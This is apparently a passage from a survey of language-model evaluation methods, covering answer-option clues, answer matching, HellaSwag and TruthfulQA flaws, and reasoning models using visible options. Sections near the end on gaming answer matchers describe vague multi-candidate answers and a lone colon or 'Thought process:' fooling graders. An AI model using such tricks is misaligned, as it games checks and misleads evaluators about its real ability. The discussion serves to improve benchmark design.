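Bits per byte over a whole text weights every byte equally, so a model can improve its score on economics papers by getting better at ordinary English. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) built a test that scores a model only on specialist terms. Their program extracts key phrases from the abstracts of research papers in a field, finds sentences in the full papers that are close in meaning to each phrase, and lists the specialist words in those sentences. It then cuts each sentence off just before one of these words. For example, a sentence about reinforcement learning stops after "Experience", and the correct next word is "Replay".

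The score is the rank of the correct token among all the tokens in the vocabulary. In the invented example, Canberra ranks second. There is no list of options, so replacing Sydney with Hobart as a wrong answer would not change that rank. For terms with several tokens, the program supplies the correct earlier tokens and averages the ranks. It also drops the best fifth and the worst fifth of the results so that a few very poor ranks don't dominate the score.

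Sharma and colleagues checked the test against 281 items they had taken by hand from a deep learning textbook, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99. The comparison covers only six models and one field, and both tests use completions, so it doesn't show that a model with good ranks can answer questions. During the training of OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, scores on 16 multiple-choice tasks levelled off about halfway, while the ranks of physics terms in the test improved for longer.

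Some items are weak tests of knowledge. In one, the model must supply the word after "the second law of", which it can do from the phrase alone. In another, the correct answer is "tropical", describing a mathematical space, but other words would also fit. Chat models mostly got worse ranks than the base models they came from, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that instruction training damages specialist knowledge. The training may only have made the models less likely to continue a research paper, as they partly acknowledge.

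### Where smooth measures fail

A smooth curve is useful only if it follows the skill a developer cares about. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably as the loss fell on only 18. On the others, performance jumped, fell, changed direction, varied too much to fit or showed no trend. Some of this may come from the choice of models, since BoolQ, a yes/no benchmark, showed no trend in one set of models and a clearer one in a set with a wider range of losses.

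The text used to measure the loss also matters. At any given loss, two training collections seemed equally good for HellaSwag when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on web pages, but one looked much better when they measured it on computer code.

The number of bits needed for an answer can also fall without the model getting better at choosing that answer. Schaeffer and Koyejo divide the bits into three parts: those for answering with one of the options at all, those for picking the right option, and those for its exact wording. In the Canberra example, each option has only one wording, so the third part is zero.

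| | One of the options | The right option | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney on the list | 0.47 bits | 1.26 bits | 1.74 bits |
| Hobart on the list | 1.40 bits | 0.34 bits | 1.74 bits |

(The first row adds up to 1.73 because of rounding.) Accuracy depends only on the middle column. In 49 trained models, most of the difference in bits per byte between vocabularies came from the bits needed to give one of the options at all, which don't affect accuracy. Many of those models came from a collection in which one network was trained with 85 different vocabularies. Across all 85, bits per byte had a correlation of only −0.30 with scores on GSM8K and −0.22 to −0.28 with scores on two programming benchmarks. These models were close in ability and their scores were noisy, so the correlation would probably be stronger across models of very different sizes.

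Results for the Pythia models support this. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, found that the probability a model gave to the reference solutions closely followed how often it solved maths problems from GSM8K. The relationship stayed stable over a roughly 100,000-fold range of compute, but it forecast the largest model's results only about as well as compute did. It also takes the large model's own probabilities as input, so anyone making a forecast before that model is trained has to predict those first.

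Another weakness of bits per byte is that it counts only the reference wording of a maths solution, although a correct solution can take many forms. If the reference is just the final number, the measure also ignores any reasoning the model would write first. A model might give "408" a tiny probability straight after "What is 17 × 24?" but still reach it reliably by first writing out 340 + 68.

*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) proposes scoring small models on reasoning instead. A much stronger model writes out a solution, and the tester measures how well the small model predicts it, giving more weight to tokens to which the stronger model assigned higher probability. Using these solutions lowered the average prediction error by 74.7% across five reasoning benchmarks, which suggests the solutions resemble ordinary training text more closely. But a small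 model that would solve the problem another way gets no credit for it.

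## Exam questions asked with and without answer options

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared multiple choice with free response on the same exam questions. They first measured how well the correct answer can be guessed from the options alone, without seeing the question. Then they checked how well several marking methods predict whether a model's written answer is right.

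### Guessing with the question hidden

Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option from a list without seeing the question. If a benchmark had no separate training questions, they trained on a random half of it and tested on the other half. The model's score is called choices-only accuracy.

| Benchmark | Chance | Choices-only accuracy | Share beyond guessing |
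|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (an expansion of GPQA) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (a repaired HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

The last column is a rough conversion. It assumes that the classifier recognises some of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest:

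share = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

By this measure, the options alone reveal the answers to about a fifth of MMLU questions and a third of MMLU-Pro questions, although MMLU-Pro is the harder test. Its developers used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, increasing the number per question from four to ten. If the classifier could tell the added options from the original four, it would score 25% by guessing among those four. The clues already present in MMLU might then raise its score to about 39%, close to the 41% it scored on MMLU-Pro.

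These scores show which clues a model could learn, and a model taking the test normally has usually not trained on the benchmark's own lists of options. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The classifier might also be using real knowledge, since an option that makes a false statement is probably wrong whatever the question was. But DeBERTa, an older network about an eighth of the size, did about as well on MMLU, HellaSwag and the two-option TruthfulQA, so the clues there can't require much knowledge. (It learned nothing from the ten-option lists.)

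### What gives the answer away

Some answer options contain easily visible clues to which one is correct. One MMLU-Pro question asks which cell components bacteria lack. The correct option lists six components, while the other nine list three each. Another question asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands. Nine options are numbers followed by "J/K", and the correct one is 0 with no unit.

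A test-taker can also infer the question from the options. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Someone might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because they notice that the other three are hard to dispose of and guess that the question is about recycling. The second strategy takes knowledge and reasoning, even though it isn't what the question was meant to test. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found both kinds of strategy in the written reasoning of 12 models that saw only the options.

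HellaSwag's options give away the answer because the correct endings come from existing texts, mostly written by people, while the first GPT model wrote the wrong ones in 2018 or 2019. For *What the HellaSwag?* (2025), Chizhov, Nee and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check all 10,042 questions in the public set. Claude marked the correct ending as nonsense in 1.5% of questions and at least one wrong ending as nonsense in 84.5%. For bad grammar, the figures were 6.1% and 39.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because each question has three wrong endings, and Claude knew which ending was correct. Still, if each wrong ending had the same independent chance of being marked as nonsense, that chance would be nearly half.

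Chizhov and colleagues then removed the questions and compared the models' new choices with their original ones. On average, 68% of the choices stayed the same, and replacing the question with "Lorem ipsum" filler gave a similar result. When Qwen 2.5 32B wrote its choice, it got 92% right with the question and 70% without it.

The 68% figure understates how much the question helped. A model that finds the right ending without the question should still choose it once the question is back, so an unchanged choice doesn't prove that the model ignored the question. OLMo 2 32B's accuracy fell from 86% to 50% when the question was removed. That is still twice what guessing would give on a test that is supposed to measure whether a model understands how situations develop.

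To repair HellaSwag, Chizhov and colleagues removed items with bad grammar, nonsense or several good endings, along with those that at least seven of ten models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They called the remaining 1,525 items GoldenSwag. Given only the options, small models scored below chance on GoldenSwag, but Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier scored 93%, compared with 87% on the original HellaSwag.

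The filtering rules may explain part of this. Chizhov and colleagues removed questions whose longest and shortest endings differed in length by more than 30%. If the difference was between 15% and 30%, they removed the question when its longest ending was correct. In the remaining questions in that range, the longest ending is always wrong, and a classifier can learn this. A score below chance is also a clue, because it means that the ending a small model ranks highest is wrong more often than a random pick would be.

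### Clues that a model may not use

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its developers originally intended models to answer in their own words, so they collected many reference answers, including false ones that were paraphrases of each other. They later made a multiple-choice version with one true answer and four or five false ones. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) explains that the paraphrases can make the true answer the odd one out. This didn't matter much at first, because the original code used option-text scoring and never showed a model the whole list, but it became a problem when other testers began to put all the options in the prompt.

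The repaired version has one true and one false answer per question, chosen by hand to be similar in form and length where possible. Evans and colleagues tested the same models on both versions and found that the scores were very highly correlated. Nearly all the models did better on the repaired version, and none did much worse. The researchers concluded that models had probably not been exploiting the flaw significantly.

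The rise in scores is weak evidence that the models weren't relying on spotting the odd one out, because guessing gets 50% with two options and at most 20% with five or six. The correlation would also be high if every model had gained about the same amount from that clue. The best evidence is that no model's score fell sharply, as it probably would have if the model had depended on the clue. The two-option version has other clues, since the classifier scored 83% on it, but the classifier needed fine-tuning to find them.

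On the entropy question, Gemma 3 27B didn't use the clue in the answer options. It was given all ten options, including the bare 0, but it calculated the change for the gas alone, about 2.88 J/K, and chose the closest option, 3.2 J/K. The total change is zero because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. The fine-tuned classifier had picked 0 without being given the question.

Balepur and colleagues describe a more direct check called a contrast set, which pairs two questions that have the same options but different answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "rain". One question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other asks what increases moisture. A model that looks only at the options has to give the same answer to both, so it can get only one right. In an earlier study by two of the same researchers, which used commonsense questions,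 no model ranked highly because of such shortcuts.

### Five ways to mark the same maths problems

Chandak and colleagues began their comparison of marking methods with the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. A rule-based program can reliably mark written answers to these problems because it recognises different forms of the same expression. A multiple-choice version also exists, so Qwen2.5-7B could answer the same problems with and without answer options.

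They compared each method's marks with the program's, using Scott's π. It has the same formula as Cohen's kappa, which Song and colleagues used for grammar tests, but a different way of working out Pₑ, the agreement expected by chance:

Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)²

The value *m* is the share of answers marked correct, averaged over the two methods. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and a π of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

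Suppose a model writes correct answers to 52 of 100 problems. On the multiple-choice version, it gets 47 of those 52 right, and also 29 of the other 48. The two results agree on 66 problems. The model scored 52% on the written test and 76% on the multiple-choice test, so *m* is 0.64, Pₑ is 0.54 and π is only 0.26. The counts are invented, but they fit what Chandak and colleagues reported for multiple choice, which was a π of 0.26, with 85% of the disagreements being problems that the model got right only in the multiple-choice version.

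| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Option-text scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Written answer, marked by DeepSeek v3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Written answer, matched to the reference answer by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Written answer, matched to the reference answer by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |

When the model judges options separately, it sees one at a time and has to accept the correct one and reject all the others. It scored about 50% this way, close to its 52% under answer matching. But agreement between the two methods was only π = 0.43, so they must have disagreed on more than a quarter of the problems.

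The first three methods were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they relied on a separate attempt by the model, while the judge and the matchers marked the same written answer that the program had marked. A model that solves a problem only some of the time would get inconsistent marks even if it took the written test twice. The low figure for multiple choice therefore means that choosing the right option was a poor guide to whether the model could produce the answer, not that the answer key was wrong about which option the model chose. To separate the effect of the multiple-choice format from ordinary variation, a tester would also need the π between two written attempts.

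The comparison between the judge and the matchers is cleaner. DeepSeek v3 improved from 0.72 to 0.98 just by getting the reference answer, and a matcher with about 1/400 as many parameters did nearly as well. A matcher only has to see that two answers mean the same thing, while a judge without the answer has to work out whether a solution is correct, which can be almost as hard as solving the problem. Judges without the answer also tend to be lenient. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), which used such judges to train other models, a nine-billion-parameter Qwen judge at its default setting accepted 70–80% of untrained models' answers, many of them wrong.

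Checking an answer directly is sometimes easier than matching it to a reference answer. If a question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop, a program can quickly check whether an answer has one. Comparing the answer with a single reference network is harder and would reject most correct answers.

### Why option-text scoring did worst

Option-text scoring, with a π of 0.07, showed almost nothing about whether Qwen2.5-7B could solve a given problem. Chandak and colleagues suggest this is because the method gives a model no chance to reason in writing. As with 17 × 24, a model may reach the answer only after some working, and competition maths usually needs a lot of it.

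If the model has not found the solution, it still gives the options different probabilities. The ranking then probably depends on features such as how common a number is, how long the expression is, or whether it looks like a typical answer to that kind of problem. These features have little to do with whether the model would solve the problem in writing.

This makes the MATH result a poor guide to how well option-text scoring does on questions that need no working. Option-text scoring found knowledge in small models that letter scoring missed, and in some tests on HellaSwag it did far better than letter scoring. A fairer test on MATH would make the model write its answer immediately, without reasoning, and compare those answers with the option-text scores. A tester could also let the model reason before scoring the options, but the reasoning would usually contain the answer, so it would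 be simpler to read it there.

### Marking by hand

A rule-based program cannot mark written answers to most questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, because the answers are in ordinary language. Two of the researchers therefore marked 800 answers to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA Diamond questions by hand. The answers came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. The two researchers could use web searches and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro answer and about five minutes on the four answers to each GPQA Diamond question.

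They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without its options and whether it had only one correct answer. The final comparison used only questions that passed both checks, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond.

On both benchmarks, the best matchers agreed with a human marker about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Even Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without the reference answer did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. More than 80% of the strongest judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

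The human markers were not experts in most of these subjects, so they also did answer matching, comparing each answer with the reference instead of deciding for themselves whether it was true. The results show that a model can replace a person at this task, but not how often the reference answer is wrong or incomplete. A judge that accepts an answer that doesn't match the reference will occasionally be right.

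### Scores and rankings without the options

Scores on the 126 GPQA Diamond questions fell by more than 20 percentage points when models had to write their answers, and the best of the 17 models scored 60%. Some of this drop is the loss of lucky guesses. A model that can produce 60% of the answers and guesses blindly among four options for the rest would score 70% on multiple choice. To reach 80%, it would need to rule out two wrong options on every question it couldn't otherwise answer. The drop alone doesn't show whether a model does this with shortcuts or with partial knowledge of physics or chemistry, which a test can reasonably reward.

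Rankings changed as well. WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond, while Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 fell on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Chandak and colleagues think the commercial models rose because their developers had optimised them for conversation. Only some of the changes were statistically significant. On 126 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of almost 9 points, so models with similar scores can easily swap places. Some changes also depended on the choice of questions. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B dropped considerably on the full MMLU-Pro, but not on the questions suited to written answers.

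A later comparison found that chatbots ranked in the same order with and without answer options. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on questions about that day's BBC News stories in six languages. Their main results come from five-option multiple choice, so they ran one day's questions in both formats as a check. Over 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three models marked the answers. All three models gave the same verdict on 94.7% of the answers.

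Multiple choice ranked the six chatbots correctly, but this doesn't contradict Chandak and colleagues, because six chatbots of very different ability are easier to rank than 17 models with similar scores. The options also helped the weakest chatbot most. Without them, GPT-4o mini lost 22 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11, so multiple choice had made the chatbots look more alike than they were. In this test, chatbots may also have used the options to decide what to search for, which would not happen in an ordinary exam.

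Older evidence also suggests that the two formats tend to rank models similarly. *EQUATOR* (2025) cites experiments on maths benchmarks in which models' multiple-choice scores correlated strongly with their scores on open questions. This is compatible with a π of 0.26. Multiple choice can be a poor guide to whether a model can solve a particular problem and still distinguish strong models from weak ones, because many of the errors on single problems average out.

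Close to the top of the scale, this averaging may not be enough. Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2026), in *EduArt*, collected 871 art-history questions in seven formats from Italian school exercises and American exams. The five models with the highest multiple-choice scores were almost level there, but far apart when all seven formats counted equally:

| Model | Multiple choice, one answer | Average of seven formats |
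|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.5% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.7% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.1% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.6% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.3% | 64.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 filled in only 23.9% of blanks correctly when it had to supply the words itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 6.2% at identifying incorrect words in a text. Spinaci and colleagues conclude that having knowledge and being able to use it are separate capabilities.

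Spinaci and colleagues' data don't establish this, because each format had its own questions. More than half of the single-answer multiple-choice questions were in English, while all the questions in the other formats were in Italian. They adjusted for language, images and the model, but could not adjust for question difficulty. After the adjustment, models did worse at filling blanks when given a list of words than when given no list. If seeing the answer were the main advantage of multiple choice, the list should have helped.

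Some of the low scores may instead come from the required answer format, since models had to reply in a strict data structure. When Spinaci and colleagues also asked for a short justification, one model's score on the word-list questions fell by 35 points and another's rose by 41. Changes that large can't reflect differences in knowledge of Renaissance painting, because the same models answered both prompts. Scores on single-answer multiple-choice questions never changed by more than 4 points.

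### When a written answer is hard to mark

Many exam questions make no sense without their options, such as those that begin "Which of the following". Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek v3 remove the MMLU-Pro questions that seemed to depend on their options, which left about 5,500 of 12,000. Of the 800 they then marked by hand, 493 were usable. In GPQA Diamond, 126 of the 198 questions remained. Law, history and psychology lost the most in MMLU-Pro, because questions in science and engineering more often have a single exact answer. A version of an exam without options can therefore test a different mix of subjects from the original.

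Other questions have several correct answers, but the reference contains only one. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders compared 624 answers with references. They wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which covers legal questions with official answers, a model grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. It wrongly accepted 0.9% and wrongly rejected 10.8%, often because an answer was correct but less specific than the official one. Scott's π for those figures is about 0.74, well below the near-perfect agreement on maths. Longer lists of acceptable answers, which someone would have to write, would help with both problems.

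A grader may also ignore the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that graders often relied on their prior knowledge instead. Benchmarks don't usually contain wrong references on purpose, but the same reliance could lead to wrong grades on a question whose correct answer is surprising, because the grader may have learned the misconception that the question is meant to test.

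Models might also learn to write answers that fool the matcher. Chandak and colleagues didn't test this, and their instructions leave some room for it. Under those instructions, an answer can contain more than the reference, including other possible correct answers, and the matcher should not judge whether the answer is true. A model with low confidence could list several candidates and might be marked correct if one of them matches.

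In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could game an answer matcher under different grading instructions. They had two models write long answers, vague answers with several possibilities, or answers that began correctly and then contradicted themselves. Scores mostly fell. On GPQA Diamond, when the matcher had to mark answers right or wrong, the vague answers turned a fail into a pass on at most 9.4% of questions. When it could give partial credit, they raised the score on 13% to 49% of questions, counting even small increases. The choice of matcher made a bigger difference than any of these strategies. Gemma 2 2B was so lenient that it sometimes marked every answer in a set as correct.

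All of these tricks used fixed prompts. Training a model against a grader gives the model thousands of chances to find a weakness, and some weaknesses are very simple. According to *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), graders may accept a response containing only a colon or the words "Thought process:" up to 80% of the time.

### Repairing multiple choice

Balepur and colleagues accept most of the criticism of multiple choice but would keep the format. They argue that asking models typical user questions and having people or other models judge the replies is closer to real use, but is hard to do for every subject, hard to reproduce and easy to game. Multiple choice also suits real tasks that consist of comparing answers, such as ranking search results.

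Balepur and colleagues first propose writing better questions, using the checklists that professional exam writers use. These would catch questions with no correct answer or more than one, which are common. In HellaSwag, Claude found another ending as good as the official one in 21% of questions. They also want the same writer, or the same model with the same settings, to produce both the right and wrong options. That rule would address the cause of HellaSwag's problem, whereas GoldenSwag filtered out faulty questions afterwards. It would also rule out adding machine-written distractors to an exam written by people, as MMLU-Pro did.

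Another proposal is to let models skip a question and to take away points for wrong answers. With *k* options, a penalty of 1 / (k − 1) makes blind guessing worthless on average. For four options that is a third of a point:

¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0

Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer does little against clues, however. A model that can rule out two of the four options still gains a third of a point on average (½ − ½ × ⅓) by guessing between the other two. Balepur and colleagues also suggest asking for a probability for each option, which rewards a model when its probabilities match how often it is right.

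To find bad questions in an existing test, they recommend item response theory, a statistical method from education. A common version gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a question's discrimination, *a*, is large, the question separates models whose ability is just below its difficulty from those just above it. If *a* is negative, weak models do better on the question than strong ones, and the answer key may well be wrong. Counting how many models get a question right would miss this, because a question that only the best model answers correctly gets the same count as one that only the worst model gets "right". Spinaci and colleagues used a simpler statistic of this kind and found 37 multiple-choice questions that all 12 models answered correctly, so those questions could not separate the models.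 But if strong models are better at exploiting clues, a question that contains clues to its answer could have a high discrimination and pass the check.

Balepur and colleagues also propose two formats that require writing. One is the free-response format that Chandak and colleagues tested. In the other, the model chooses an option and justifies it. For example, a model might pick "fuel" when asked what heat, light and sound are all forms of, and then explain that they are all forms of energy. The explanation shows that it knew the answer but picked the wrong option. Someone has to mark the explanations, which brings back some of the difficulty that multiple choice was meant to avoid.

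Testers can use both formats. Chandak and colleagues found that written answers cost no more to test, because models wrote longer replies when they could see the options ("Reasoning models that can see the answer options" covers how models use the options). The researchers recommend publishing multiple-choice scores next to answer-matching scores for now, since a model can't raise its score against an answer key by writing persuasively. If a model did well only when another model marked its answers, that would be a reason to read the answers.

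## Reasoning models that can see the answer options

Chandak and colleagues noticed that models wrote longer replies when they could see the options. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, have the most room to use the options. They can compare them, try each one against the question, or pick the one nearest to a number they calculated.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2026), in *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, measured how much seeing the answer options helps. They tested 27 language models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They varied whether and when the models saw the options, so they dropped MMLU questions that don't make sense without them.

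### Options before, after or never

| Format | Before reasoning, the model sees | After reasoning, the model |
|---|---|---|
| Options first | The question and the options | Chooses an option |
| Free response | The question | Writes its own answer |
| Reasoning first | The question | Sees the options and chooses one, with or without more reasoning |
| Options only | The options | Chooses an option |

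In a further variation, "no other option is correct" replaced one of the options, which was sometimes the right one.

Lucky guesses alone will make a multiple-choice score higher than a free-response score. If a model can produce the answer to a share *f* of the questions and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest, its expected multiple-choice score is

f + (1 − f) / k

If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, its expected multiple-choice accuracy is 0.75*f* + 0.25, where *f* is its free-response accuracy. A model that scores 60% in free response should therefore score 70% on multiple choice. If it scores 85%, random guessing leaves 15 points unexplained. Even if it could rule out two wrong options on every question it couldn't answer, and guessed between the other two, it would reach only 80%.

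Nearly every model scored higher with the options first than this correction predicts. Before the correction, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options first than in free response, and the gap tended to be larger for reasoning models. A model that scores high in free response has less room to gain from the options. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% in free response, so the options could add at most 22.7 points, of which blind guessing would account for 5.7. This limit is partly why the reasoning models that gained most were mostly small, with fewer than 32 billion parameters.

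Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-response performance as long as the models did all their reasoning before they saw the options, so the gap between the two formats comes mainly from reasoning with the options in view. But a model that reasons first must still match its answer to a letter, and some models do this poorly. After a correct free response, DeepSeek-R1 70B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, chose the wrong letter only 4% of the time, while Qwen2.5-32B did so 67.5% of the time. To allow for these errors in part of their analysis, Raman and colleagues gave a model the point if it was right in either format. Without this allowance, testers who use the format would badly underrate some models.

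They also tried to separate two ways of gaining from the options. A model can find clues in the options alone, or it can use the options together with the question. They estimated the second gain as

E = (A_first − A_only) − (A_after − 1/k)

Here A_first is accuracy with the options first, A_only is accuracy with only the options, and A_after is the combined accuracy for free response and reasoning first. Suppose the model that scores 85% with the options first scores 35% with only the options and has a combined accuracy of 70%. Then E is (85 − 35) − (70 − 25), or 5 points. The other 10 points of the 15-point gap between 85% and 70% are attributed to clues in the options. E is probably too small, because a model could also have solved some of the questions it can guess from the options alone.

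E was positive for all but one of the models in this comparison, and it was higher for the Qwen3 reasoning models than for any model without reasoning training. Raman and colleagues could include Qwen3 because they could switch off its reasoning for the second step, when the options appear. When reasoning models could reason again at that step, they did better than when the options came first, but they also had two rounds of reasoning and two chances to score.

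### Elimination, working backwards and the nearest value

Working backwards means starting from the options and checking which one fits. Suppose a question asks for the smallest positive number that leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7, and the options are 17, 23, 38 and 47. A model that sees the options can test each one by division and find that only 23 fits, whereas without them it would have to know a method or search for the number.

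A cruder strategy is to pick the option nearest to a calculated answer that isn't on the list, as Gemma 3 27B did after making a mistake on the entropy question. Raman and colleagues counted how often this could explain a right answer, using the questions each model got right when shown the options first but wrong in free response. For reasoning models, the right option was nearest to the wrong free-response answer about 23% of the time. The share was 59% for Gemma 3 27B and 86% for Gemma 3 12B, neither of which is a reasoning model. The free-response answer comes from a separate attempt, so the count will miss cases where the model made a different mistake when it saw the options. Even so, most of the reasoning models' gain must come from something else.

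A model's written reasoning can show it eliminating answer options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, a model that could see only the options rejected two of them because spiders eat insects, not grass, and rabbits eat plants, not mice. Such passages show that models can use elimination, but they don't show how much it raises their scores when they can also see the question.

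These strategies also make wrong answers harder to interpret. Teachers often write each distractor to match a particular mistake, such as forgetting to convert units, so that a pupil's choice shows what went wrong. Raman and colleagues found that a model's wrong choice is often misleading about its actual mistake. For example, a model that dropped a minus sign may pick the option written for pupils who forgot to convert units, because that option is closest to the answer it calculated.

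Harder distractors do not reliably solve the problem. After correcting for the number of options, Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models still benefited more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models did from MMLU's. *BenchMarker*, which audited 12 benchmarks, found that repairs with model-written distractors lowered scores as intended but also introduced implausible options and gave some questions several correct answers.

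Strong distractors seem more useful in training. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning that rewards a model for each correct choice. Weak distractors let the model earn rewards by guessing or elimination, but strong ones made training effective even with only two options per question. However, a developer can judge that training by its results on other tests, while a tester has only the multiple-choice score.

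### When the right answer is missing

A model that checks every option should notice when none of them is right. Raman and colleagues tested this by letting models reason first and then showing them the options, with one replaced by "no other option is correct". Most models scored 2 to 15 points lower than when they saw the full list from the start.

They measured how well each model spotted a missing answer with two numbers:

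precision = correct choices of "no other option is correct" / all choices of it

recall = correct choices of "no other option is correct" / all questions where it was right

DeepSeek-R1 70B chose "no other option is correct" with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.58, so it picked a wrong option on 42% of the questions where the correct answer was missing. When the correct answer was listed, it chose "no other option is correct" only about 6% of the time, so it was not simply favoring that phrase. This pattern suggests that it often picked the most plausible option instead of testing each one. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, did much worse, with a precision of 0.21 and a recall of 0.36.

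When the question was hidden, reasoning models chose the "none" option 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. Other models chose it 30% of the time. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models often treated such items as trick questions, to which "none" is a common answer. A test that includes this option therefore also measures what the model has learned about exams.

### Medical exams with the answer removed

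In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions. They then ran six models on both versions of those 68, asking for a chain of thought each time.

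| Model | Original question | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the fewest points. With 68 questions, the confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss runs from about 3 to 19 points. The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26 and 37 points, but the paper's text and table don't match on how much each one lost.

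Bedi and colleagues go too far in arguing that, because the clinical reasoning hasn't changed, a model that reasons through the medicine should do equally well on both versions. If a question is about the best next step, the original version only requires the model to find the best step on the list. The altered version requires it to judge that none of the remaining steps is good enough, which can be a harder decision about the same patient. The clinician's check supports this, since "None of the other answers" was not the right answer on 32 of the 100 altered questions.

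The design is also flawed because "None of the other answers" was correct on all 68 altered questions. A model that always chose it would score 100%, and a model that tended to avoid it would lose points however much medicine it knew. To separate these tendencies from medical knowledge, the test would need some questions where the phrase was a wrong option. Raman and colleagues use precision and recall to make this distinction.

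The drop still matters for anyone who gives a model a list of suspected diagnoses, because the patient may have something else. Llama-3.3-70B missed more than half of the cases where nothing on the list was right.

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a stricter procedure. It keeps only the MedQA questions that a model first answers correctly, and tells the model that more than one option may be correct. It then alters the questions in several ways, such as replacing the correct option with a phrase like "none of the options are correct". Missing knowledge is then a less likely cause of failure, but still a possible one, because some of the first correct answers will have been lucky guesses.

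### Calculations in environmental science

Answer options help in a different way when the answer is a number. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 670 atmospheric science problems from an existing four-option benchmark. In one condition, a model saw the options and returned a letter. In the other, it had to write a short Python program to calculate the answer, and the researchers ran it and compared the output with the reference answer.

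The researchers ruled out three other explanations for the gap, including near misses and lucky guesses. They accepted any calculated answer within 20% of the reference. They also corrected the multiple-choice score for guessing, so that 25% counts as 0, using the same formula that converts choices-only accuracy into a share beyond guessing.

They also audited the answer key. The 670 problems came from 67 templates filled with different numbers, and 19 templates had faulty answers. Removing the problems made from those templates left 480.

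| Model | Options shown | Corrected for guessing | Options hidden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 95.3% | 79.8% | 15.5 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.8% | 81.1% | 69.0% | 12.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 90.0% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 26.7 points |

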